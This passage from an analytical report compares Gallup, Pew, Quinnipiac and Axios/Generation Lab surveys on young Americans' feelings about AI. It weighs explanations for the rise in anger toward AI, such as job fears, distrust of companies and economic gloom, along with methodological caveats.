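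Pew Research Center's weighting also covers characteristics missing from what Gallup disclosed. In both years, Pew adjusted its sample for party affiliation within each age group, how people voted in 2024, how often they use the internet, and the usual characteristics such as education and race. A chance surplus of young Democrats or of people who are rarely online is therefore unlikely to have produced the rise in concern.

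Gallup and Pew both rely on standing panels that most of the people they approach never join. Pew puts its cumulative response rate at 3%, and Gallup's general figures imply a rate of roughly 4%. A change in who was willing to take surveys could therefore have skewed both pollsters' results, though there is no obvious reason for such a change.

The two surveys also cover different months. The year Gallup measured ended in early March 2026 and Pew's ended in late June, so some of the eight-point change Pew found may have happened after Gallup had finished.

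### Rising concern and steady anxiety

Pew's result can be consistent with Gallup's finding that anxiety barely moved, because Pew's respondents weigh one feeling against the other. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 are equally excited and anxious about AI, and that ten of them lose their excitement but become no more anxious. Gallup would record a ten-point fall in excitement and no change in anxiety, while Pew would record a ten-point rise in the share more concerned than excited.

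The published figures fit this pattern reasonably well. Subtracting the other two answers leaves about 39% of under-30s in 2025 who felt equally excited and concerned (or did not answer), and about 34% in 2026. On balance, about five points of the eight-point rise in mainly concerned respondents came from people with evenly mixed feelings, and three from people who had been mainly excited. Pew's survey doesn't show whether people lost excitement or gained concern, so anxiety may also have grown.

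### Quinnipiac's two polls

Quinnipiac University polls by telephone, with live interviewers calling randomly generated numbers, so it doesn't depend on a panel. It asked adults in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 55% in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The margin of error for that change is about ±4.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise.

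Both polls give results by generation. Their Gen Z groups include only adults, born from 1997 to 2007 in the 2025 poll and from 1997 to 2008 in the 2026 poll.

| AI in day-to-day life | More harm, 2025 | More harm, 2026 | More good, 2025 | More good, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z adults | 42% | 55% | 47% | 36% |
| Millennials (born 1981–1996) | 40% | 52% | 44% | 40% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 42% | 57% | 40% | 33% |
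| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 51% | 58% | 30% | 33% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 43% | 48% | 23% | 22% |
| All adults | 44% | 55% | 38% | 34% |

In 2025 Gen Z adults were the most hopeful generation by this measure, with slightly more of them expecting good than harm. A year later, the share expecting harm was 19 points higher than the share expecting good. Quinnipiac did not publish the number of Gen Z respondents with these results, so it is unclear whether the 13-point rise in expected harm is statistically significant. It would be if Gen Z made up a fifth of each sample, which gives a margin of error of about ±10 points, but not if they made up a tenth, which gives about ±14.

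Quinnipiac's polls are weaker evidence than Pew's that the change was specific to young people. The share expecting harm rose by 12 points among Millennials and 15 among Gen X, about as much as in Gen Z. Some of the rise came from people forming an opinion, since the share of all adults without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting harm rose from 47% to 60% in Gen Z but hardly changed among Baby Boomers, at 63% and 64%. The oldest adults' views were steady in both Pew's and Quinnipiac's data. The results differ for people in late middle age, who became less concerned in Pew's data and more pessimistic in Quinnipiac's.

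The order of the questions may have affected Quinnipiac's trend. In 2025, interviewers asked how often people used AI tools, and for what, just before asking about good and harm, which may have reminded people of useful things. In 2026, they asked how excited and how concerned people were a few questions before asking about good and harm. This difference could have pushed some answers toward harm, though probably not enough to explain the 11-point change.

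The questions about excitement and concern were new in 2026, so the results can't show whether Gen Z had become less excited. In 2025, Quinnipiac University reported concern only about particular risks, such as AI weakening young people's ability to think for themselves. In March 2026, 35% of Gen Z adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 78% were very or somewhat concerned. The figures for all adults were almost the same, at 35% and 80%. Only 4% of Gen Z adults were "very excited", compared with 12% of Millennials.

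Answers to two other questions that Quinnipiac repeated changed much less. The share of Gen Z adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in education went from 64% to 68%, and the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time went from 30% to 26%. Both differences could be due to chance because the groups were small. The shares who were pessimistic about AI in medicine, 24% in 2025 and 48% in 2026, aren't comparable because Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances" the first year and "health care" the second.

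### Why the sizes can't be compared

The three pollsters' latest figures for young people differ so widely that they might seem to describe different generations.

| | Gallup, February–March 2026 | Pew, June 2026 | Quinnipiac, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 14 to 29 | 18 to 29 | Adults born 1997 or later |
| Method | Web | Mostly web | Telephone |
| Excitement | 22% agree that AI makes them excited | 11% more excited than concerned | 35% very or somewhat excited |
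| Worry | 42% agree that AI makes them anxious | 55% more concerned than excited | 78% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the difference between the surveys' results comes from the answer choices they offered. Someone with mixed feelings about AI could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat excited and somewhat concerned and be counted under both, while Pew would count her under neither if she said she felt the two equally. In Gallup's survey, she might choose "neither agree nor disagree" for excitement, because the statement has no milder version. "Concerned" is also a weaker word than "anxious", and people can be concerned about AI's effect on others without feeling anxious themselves.

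For the same reason, the 14-point fall in excitement that Gallup found and the three-point fall that Pew found measure different things. Gallup counted everyone who agreed they were excited, while Pew counted only those whose excitement outweighed their concern. Pew's figure started at 14%, so a fall as large as Gallup's would have taken it to zero. In relative terms, excitement fell by 39% in Gallup's surveys and by about 21% in Pew's, but these percentages can't be compared either, because the surveys counted different groups. The surveys can be compared only on the direction of change and on whether each change is larger than its own margin of error.

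### Young adults who say they are comfortable with AI

One poll appears to show the opposite trend. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. The research firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people for Axios between July 29 and August 4, 2026.

This is consistent with Gallup's result. At most 29% of these young adults had become less comfortable, but Gallup's changes don't require a larger share than that. Excitement would fall 14 points if 14 people in 100 lost it and nobody gained it, and anger would rise nine points if nine in 100 became angry and nobody stopped being angry, so most people's feelings could have stayed the same.

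The 71% also includes people who were uncomfortable with AI in 2025 and just as uncomfortable in 2026. And people can become more comfortable with AI without liking it more. A student who has learned to handle a chatbot may be both more at ease with it and less excited by it because it is no longer new.

Talev gives no separate figures for "as comfortable" and "more comfortable", and the meaning of the result depends on them. If 10% had become more comfortable and 29% less, young adults would have cooled toward AI, much as Gallup found. If 45% had become more comfortable, many more would have warmed to AI than cooled, which would be hard to reconcile with a broad loss of excitement and a rise in anger. The explanation would then have to be that opinion had changed since the spring, that comfort with AI was almost unrelated to feelings about it, or that one of the samples was very unrepresentative.

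A sudden turn is unlikely, since Pew found high concern among under-30s only about a month before the Generation Lab poll. If the results did conflict, Gallup's and Pew's would deserve more weight because they compare answers people gave at two different times. Generation Lab asked people to remember how they had felt a year before, and memories of past attitudes tend to drift toward present ones. Axios called the sample representative without explaining how Generation Lab recruited it. The published margin of ±3.01 points is about what a simple random sample of that size would have, so it doesn't seem to account for weighting. The poll also included Millennials in their early thirties and left out everyone under 18.

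### Anger has no outside check

A search found no other repeated survey, in the United States or abroad, that asks young people whether AI makes them angry or hopeful. One may exist, but Gallup's two surveys are the only evidence found for the nine-point rise in anger. Gallup does not appear to have repeated the questions since April 2026. Its August release for the annual Gen Z study with the Walton Family Foundation was about engagement and support at school.

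Gallup has also published a survey of 37 countries, in which optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, though Western countries were highly worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). The survey shows that American feelings about AI are not universal, but it doesn't test whether young Americans' feelings changed.

Quinnipiac's polls provide a partial check on Gallup's findings about hope. The share of Gen Z adults who expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives fell from 47% to 36%. This expectation is similar to hope, but someone can expect AI to be useful in small ways without feeling hopeful about it.

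The closest evidence on anger is a Quinnipiac University question about whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. The share of Gen Z adults who said they did not rose from 36% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, while the share who said they didn't know enough to judge fell from 56% to 39%. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI also rose, from 67% to 78%. If anger involves holding somebody responsible, as appraisal theory proposes, then more young adults had someone to be angry at in 2026. But a person can believe that AI companies serve other people's interests without being angry about it. Among adults of all ages, the share who said AI's leaders did not represent their interests also rose, from 37% to 47%.

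No comparable survey covers the youngest part of Gallup's sample. Pew's trend, Quinnipiac's polls and the Generation Lab poll cover only adults, while K-12 students made up roughly a third of Gen Z in Gallup's surveys. If feelings changed differently among 14- to 17-year-olds than among young adults, these polls could not have detected it.

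## What might explain the change

Gallup published no question in either year about why respondents felt as they did about AI, so every proposed cause is an inference. In the 2026 report, Gallup wrote only that growing skepticism "may be related to" concerns about work and learning.

A good explanation has to fit several facts at once. Excitement fell at every level of AI use, most of the added anger came from people who did not use AI daily, anxiety hardly moved, and use did not fall. The cause must also be something that changed between March 2025 and early March 2026. A problem that was just as bad in 2025 could explain why Gen Z was wary of AI, but not why it became warier. (The calculations and margins of error below are not the pollsters' or researchers' own unless the text says so.)

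### Fear of losing jobs to AI

Gallup's Zach Hrynowski suggested to Axios that anger may be rising because AI is worsening the job prospects of entry-level workers. On this view, someone looking for a first job, unlike someone in mid-career, cannot play around with AI without feeling threatened. Hrynowski described to The 74 a hypothetical student who had paid for four years of college and then found AI upending the industry.

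If Hrynowski is right, young people's expectations about jobs should have worsened between the two surveys, and several polls found that they did. Of these, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports an annual survey with Bentley University, matches the timing most closely.

| Opinion | Group | Earlier survey | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits (Gallup) | Employed Gen Z | 37% (2025) | 48% |
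| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup and Bentley University) | Ages 18–29 | 62% (2025) | 75% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew, in Park) | Ages 18–29 | 61% (2024) | 73% |

The 11-point rise among Gen Z workers is probably larger than the margin of error, which would be about ±6.5 points if three-quarters of the respondents who had left school had jobs. The slight change in the question's wording adds some doubt. The Bentley survey also found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

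Two other polls, one taken between Gallup's surveys and one just after them, found that most young adults worried about AI's effect on jobs. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), which surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 that November, 59% considered AI a threat to their job prospects, more than said the same of outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%). In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 81% of Gen Z adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 71% of Millennials and 57% of the oldest generation.

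Young people were much less worried about the jobs they already had. Only 26% of employed Gen Z adults told Quinnipiac University they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 53% were not concerned at all. The two answers can be consistent, since a student who works in a café may be confident that AI won't take that job and still fear for a planned career in accounting.

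On the same question, 34% of employed Millennials were concerned about their own jobs, eight points more than in Gen Z. The poll included only 800 employed people of all ages, so that gap could be chance, but the result gives little support to the idea that older workers feel safer.

Some students have acted on their worries. The 74 cites another Gallup study in which 42% of bachelor's degree students had reconsidered their major because of AI, and Lichtenberg reports that 16% of college students had already changed theirs.

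### Whether AI has reduced junior hiring

People can fear losing work to AI whether or not anyone has lost a job to it. The most detailed evidence of actual losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, measured by how many of their tasks a large language model could help with or take over, then compares employment in more and less exposed occupations among workers of different ages.

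From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The losses were largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them.

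Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education requirements, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some trends in exposed and less exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.

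Critics of the study's first version, published in August 2025, proposed other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to excessive hiring by technology companies after the pandemic or to distortions from remote work. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes young people's difficulties to a job market in which firms are hiring and laying off few people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it persists when they exclude technology firms and account for remote work.

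A second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), tested whether recent graduates were having more trouble finding work. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to examine 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They found no significant rise in unemployment, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Adding graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change the result.

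Both studies could be right. Graduates who can't find work in an exposed occupation may take jobs in another, which would reduce employment in the first without raising unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also consider the household survey too imprecise for groups this small, so it could miss a moderate effect. Other research is just as divided. Fairlie and Wu cite four papers that found sizable declines and four that found limited effects or favored other explanations. Lichtenberg describes another study, a Harvard working paper on 62 million workers, which found that junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI. But those companies may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

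Even if AI caused the whole shortfall in the ADP data, the lost jobs could directly account for only a small part of the rise in anger. People aged 22 to 25 make up about a quarter of Gen Z. If all of them would otherwise have had jobs, half in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall in those occupations would amount to about 2% of Gen Z, while anger rose by nine points. One missing job can disappoint many applicants, and their friends hear about it, but most of the newly angry people can't have lost a job to AI themselves.

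The timing also makes hiring a weaker explanation. By the same measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, four months after Gallup's first survey, and it grew by only four percentage points in the next 11 months. Public discussion may have changed more than hiring did. The first version of the ADP study came out between the two Gallup surveys, and Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Warnings like that reach people of every age and occupation, including high school students who have never applied for a job.

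### Learning and thinking

Young people may also have soured on AI because they came to think it was bad for their minds. Fewer of them agreed in 2026 than in 2025 that AI could help them work or learn faster. In 2026, 80% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning harder. Gallup published no 2025 figure for that question, so it's unclear whether this worry had grown.

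Gallup did ask in both years whether AI would help or hurt three mental abilities.

| Ability | Help, 2025 | Help, 2026 | Hurt, 2025 | Hurt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for accurate information | 43% | 37% | 38% | 39% |
| Coming up with new ideas | 42% | 31% | 36% | 38% |
| Thinking carefully about information | 22% | 25% | 49% | 42% |

The 2025 figures come from Gallup's first report and the 2026 figures from its article on the second survey. The share of people expecting AI to help with searching and new ideas fell significantly, but the share expecting harm rose by only one or two points, which could be chance. On balance, people moved from expecting help to expecting neither help nor harm. For new ideas, that group grew from about 22% to 31%.

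Young people therefore seem to have become less impressed with AI rather than more convinced that it would harm them. This fits the loss of excitement and hope well, because people who expect less from a tool have less to be excited about. It explains anger poorly, because the belief most likely to cause anger, that AI does harm, did not increase by more than sampling error on any of the three questions.

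New research could have given people reasons to worry. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, cite a June 2025 MIT Media Lab preprint in which people who wrote an essay with a language model remembered it less well and struggled to quote from it. Parents may have passed on similar warnings. In 2026, 59% of K-12 students had talked to their parents about AI, and 79% of those had discussed the risk of relying on it too much. Yet the share of Gen Z who expected AI to harm careful thinking did not rise.

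### The drop in concern about careful thinking

Gallup described concerns about critical thinking as not significantly different from 2025, although the share in the last row of the table fell seven points, well outside the margin of error.

A misprint is unlikely. Gallup gave the 49% in the summary and the detailed findings of the 2025 report, and Axios' *Gen Z is still anxiously using AI* (2025) repeated it. The 42% appears in the 2026 report and Gallup's own article. Gallup might have revised the 2025 figure later, as it did with the share of workers who saw more risk than benefit. But that revision was one point, and the 2025 figure would have to drop to about 46% for the change to no longer be significant.

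The most likely explanation is that Gallup tested the share who expected AI to help. It reported declines of six and 11 points in that share for the other two abilities. If it ran the same test for careful thinking, it would have compared 22% with 25%, and a three-point rise is within the margin of error of about ±3.7 points. The result would then be correct, but "concerns" would be the wrong word for it. Gallup could settle this by publishing the test.

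If the drop in concern about careful thinking is real, it is evidence against the idea that this concern made young people angrier, because anger became more common over the same period. The safest reading is that the concern did not grow.

### Pressure to use AI

People often resent being made to do something, even when they would have done it willingly. Schools adopted AI quickly between the two surveys, while students' feelings about it were probably getting worse. The share of K-12 students who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%, and the share with access to AI tools on school computers rose from 36% to 49%. Gen Z's overall use stayed about level. Hrynowski told Walsh that students recognize they have to be familiar with AI "even if it makes me angry".

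The new school rules were mostly permissive. Among students whose schools had rules, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Multiplying by the share of schools with rules gives an increase from about 28% to about 48% of all K-12 students with explicit permission, while the share whose schools had rules but didn't give them permission grew only from about 23% to 26%. These figures cover permission to use AI, and Gallup published none on whether schools required it. Many students had also wanted more AI in school, with 52% agreeing in 2025 that schools should be required to teach them how to use it.

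There is even less sign that students are being made to use AI in college, where Hrynowski suspects much of the change took place. In a Gallup survey that Lichtenberg cites, more than half of college students said their school discouraged AI (42%) or banned it (11%). Only 21% of employed Gen Z adults told Quinnipiac University that they used AI in their jobs, compared with 37% of Millennials.

Some young workers seem to resent AI at work. Lichtenberg reports that 44% of Gen Z workers admitted to sabotaging their company's introduction of AI, compared with 29% of workers overall. This is a single measurement, so it can't show an increase, and the workers may have been protecting their jobs rather than objecting to being told what to do. People can also feel pressure outside school and work, such as when an app they already use adds AI features they didn't ask for, but none of the surveys measured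 this.

Hrynowski, however, told Walsh that a teacher's guidance makes students less anxious and angry. Anger should have risen most among students whose schools had newly adopted AI if resentment was the stronger effect, and least if guidance was. Gallup's published results don't show which was stronger, because they don't relate school rules to feelings about AI. In the 2025 report, students whose schools banned AI felt less prepared to use it than those whose schools had no clear policy, so a school can have rules without giving helpful guidance.

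Whichever effect is stronger, school rules probably made little difference to the overall change. The share of K-12 students covered by rules rose from 51% to 74%, but K-12 students were only a little over a third of Gen Z, so just 8% or 9% of the generation was newly covered. Even if the rules had raised anger among those students by 30 points, the overall figure would have risen by less than three points.

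### General gloom

Young Americans had been growing more pessimistic about the job market for reasons that may have little to do with AI, and that pessimism could have affected their feelings about technology. In Gallup's *Young Americans' Job Market Pessimism Stands Out Globally* (2026), the share of Americans aged 15 to 34 who thought it was a good time to find a job locally fell from 70% in 2023 to 55% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Among those aged 55 and over, 64% still thought so in 2025.

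Young adults were pessimistic about more than jobs. In the Harvard poll, 13% thought the country was headed in the right direction and 30% expected to be better off than their parents. *Young Americans are more pessimistic about jobs than their parents* (Riccardi, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults under 35 described the economy as poor in April 2026, compared with about six in ten of those 55 and over.

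The pattern by age offers some support for a spillover. From 2023 to 2025, optimism about finding a job fell by 27 points among people aged 15 to 34, by 15 among those aged 35 to 54, and by six among older people. In Pew's surveys from 2024 to 2026, concern about AI also rose far more among adults under 30 than in any older group. But young and old people differ in many ways, and two trends that affect the same age groups may be unrelated.

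The timing fits less well. At least 15 points of the 27-point fall in job optimism came before 2025, when Gen Z was still nearly as excited about AI as anxious about it. Gallup took its latest reading between June 14 and July 16, 2025, about four months after the first AI survey, so some of the remaining 12-point fall may also have come too early to explain the change. OPB's *It's a bad time to hunt for new jobs* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 only about two in ten workers aged 18 to 34 thought it was a good time to find a job. That survey used a slightly different question, so it can't show how much further optimism had fallen. Pessimism about jobs could explain the change only if it deepened considerably after March 2025 or took a year to affect how Gen Z felt about AI.

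In Gallup's May 2025 survey, most of Gen Z still expected a great future for themselves, so they were not gloomy about everything. A general bad mood should have made them more anxious about AI as well as angrier, but their anxiety did not rise.

Worry about AI could equally have lowered confidence in the job market. Gallup raises this possibility but notes that its data do not measure it directly. Among the young, optimism fell most for women, people with the most schooling and those without a full-time job. Highly educated young people without a full-time job have the most reason to worry about AI in office work, but they would also suffer most from any slowdown in hiring. The job-market poll therefore can't separate fear of AI from general pessimism.

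### Distrust of the companies behind AI

Hrynowski told The 74 that young people may also have carried their distrust of social media over to AI. Many of them came of age as the US surgeon general was calling for warning labels on social media. The 74 also mentions two jury verdicts against Meta in March 2026 over harm to young people, but Gallup finished its survey on March 4, so the verdicts probably came too late to affect the answers. Stewart and Tanner describe students booing speakers who praised AI at spring graduation ceremonies, which probably also came too late.

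Stewart and Tanner of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, trace the backlash to a decade of falling trust in technology firms, with the steepest fall among the young. A decline that slow can't by itself explain a nine-point rise in anger within a year. But young adults' trust in how companies use AI fell much faster. In the Bentley survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among adults of all ages, the share with at least some trust fell only from 31% to 27%.

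These figures match the rise in anger in timing, size and age group better than any other evidence on causes. But they also come from Gallup, so any fault in how it reaches young people may affect both results. Distrust may also not be a separate cause, because someone who is angry about AI for another reason, such as a failed job search, will probably say that businesses can't be trusted with it.

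Young people also have more specific complaints. Stewart and Tanner cite surveys in which 54% of adults under 30 thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 58% thought AI would make it harder for people to form meaningful relationships. Each figure comes from a single point in time, so it is unclear whether either complaint became more common between Gallup's surveys.

### Which causes fit more anger but no more anxiety

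Growing distrust of businesses fits the pattern most naturally, since anger usually involves blaming someone and anxiety involves uncertainty. People who decide that companies are using AI irresponsibly have someone to blame, but they don't necessarily feel more threatened than before.

Fear of losing work explains the change less well, because a threat to their careers should make people anxious. It could still be a cause if young people went from wondering whether AI would take jobs to assuming it would. The falling share who thought AI might create jobs is consistent with that shift. People who expect job losses and blame employers or AI companies can become angrier without becoming more anxious.

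Opposite changes among adults and students could also have canceled out. Suppose anxiety about jobs rose by five points among Gen Z adults, while anxiety among K-12 students fell by six as they became more confident with AI. Students make up 37% of the total, so overall anxiety would rise by about one point, as it did in the published figures. The steady total therefore weakens the jobs explanation but doesn't rule it out.

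Resentment at having to use AI would also produce more anger than anxiety, but there is little evidence that many more young people had to use it in 2026. Gloom about the economy should have raised both anger and anxiety. Disappointment with AI as a tool for work and learning explains the loss of excitement and hope better than it explains the anger. The most plausible account is that excitement fell because AI came to seem less useful, while expected job losses and distrust of the companies involved made some people angrier. The evidence is circumstantial, since no published survey links individual respondents' anger to their views on jobs or companies.

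Gallup may already be able to partly test whether fear for jobs made Gen Z angrier about AI. In both years, it asked workers about the risks of AI in the workforce and whether AI made them angry. If fear for jobs drove the change, anger should have risen mainly among workers who saw more risk than benefit, or because more workers came to hold that view. If anger rose just as much among workers who saw more benefit than risk, something else was probably responsible. Gallup could similarly compare students whose schools have AI rules with those whose schools do not.

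Following the same people for a year would be more informative. Researchers could record each person's occupation or college major, rank it by exposure to AI as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, and see who became angry. If the jobs explanation is right, anger should rise more among accounting students than among nursing students, assuming accounting ranks as more exposed. If anger rose equally in both groups, distrust or a general mood would be a more likely explanation.

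A survey in other countries could test whether gloom about the economy soured young Americans on AI. Gallup found that young people's confidence in the job market fell in the United States but held up in most other advanced economies. If gloom was the cause, young people in those countries should have kept more of their excitement about AI. If they became just as angry about it over the same period, the American job market can't be the main reason.
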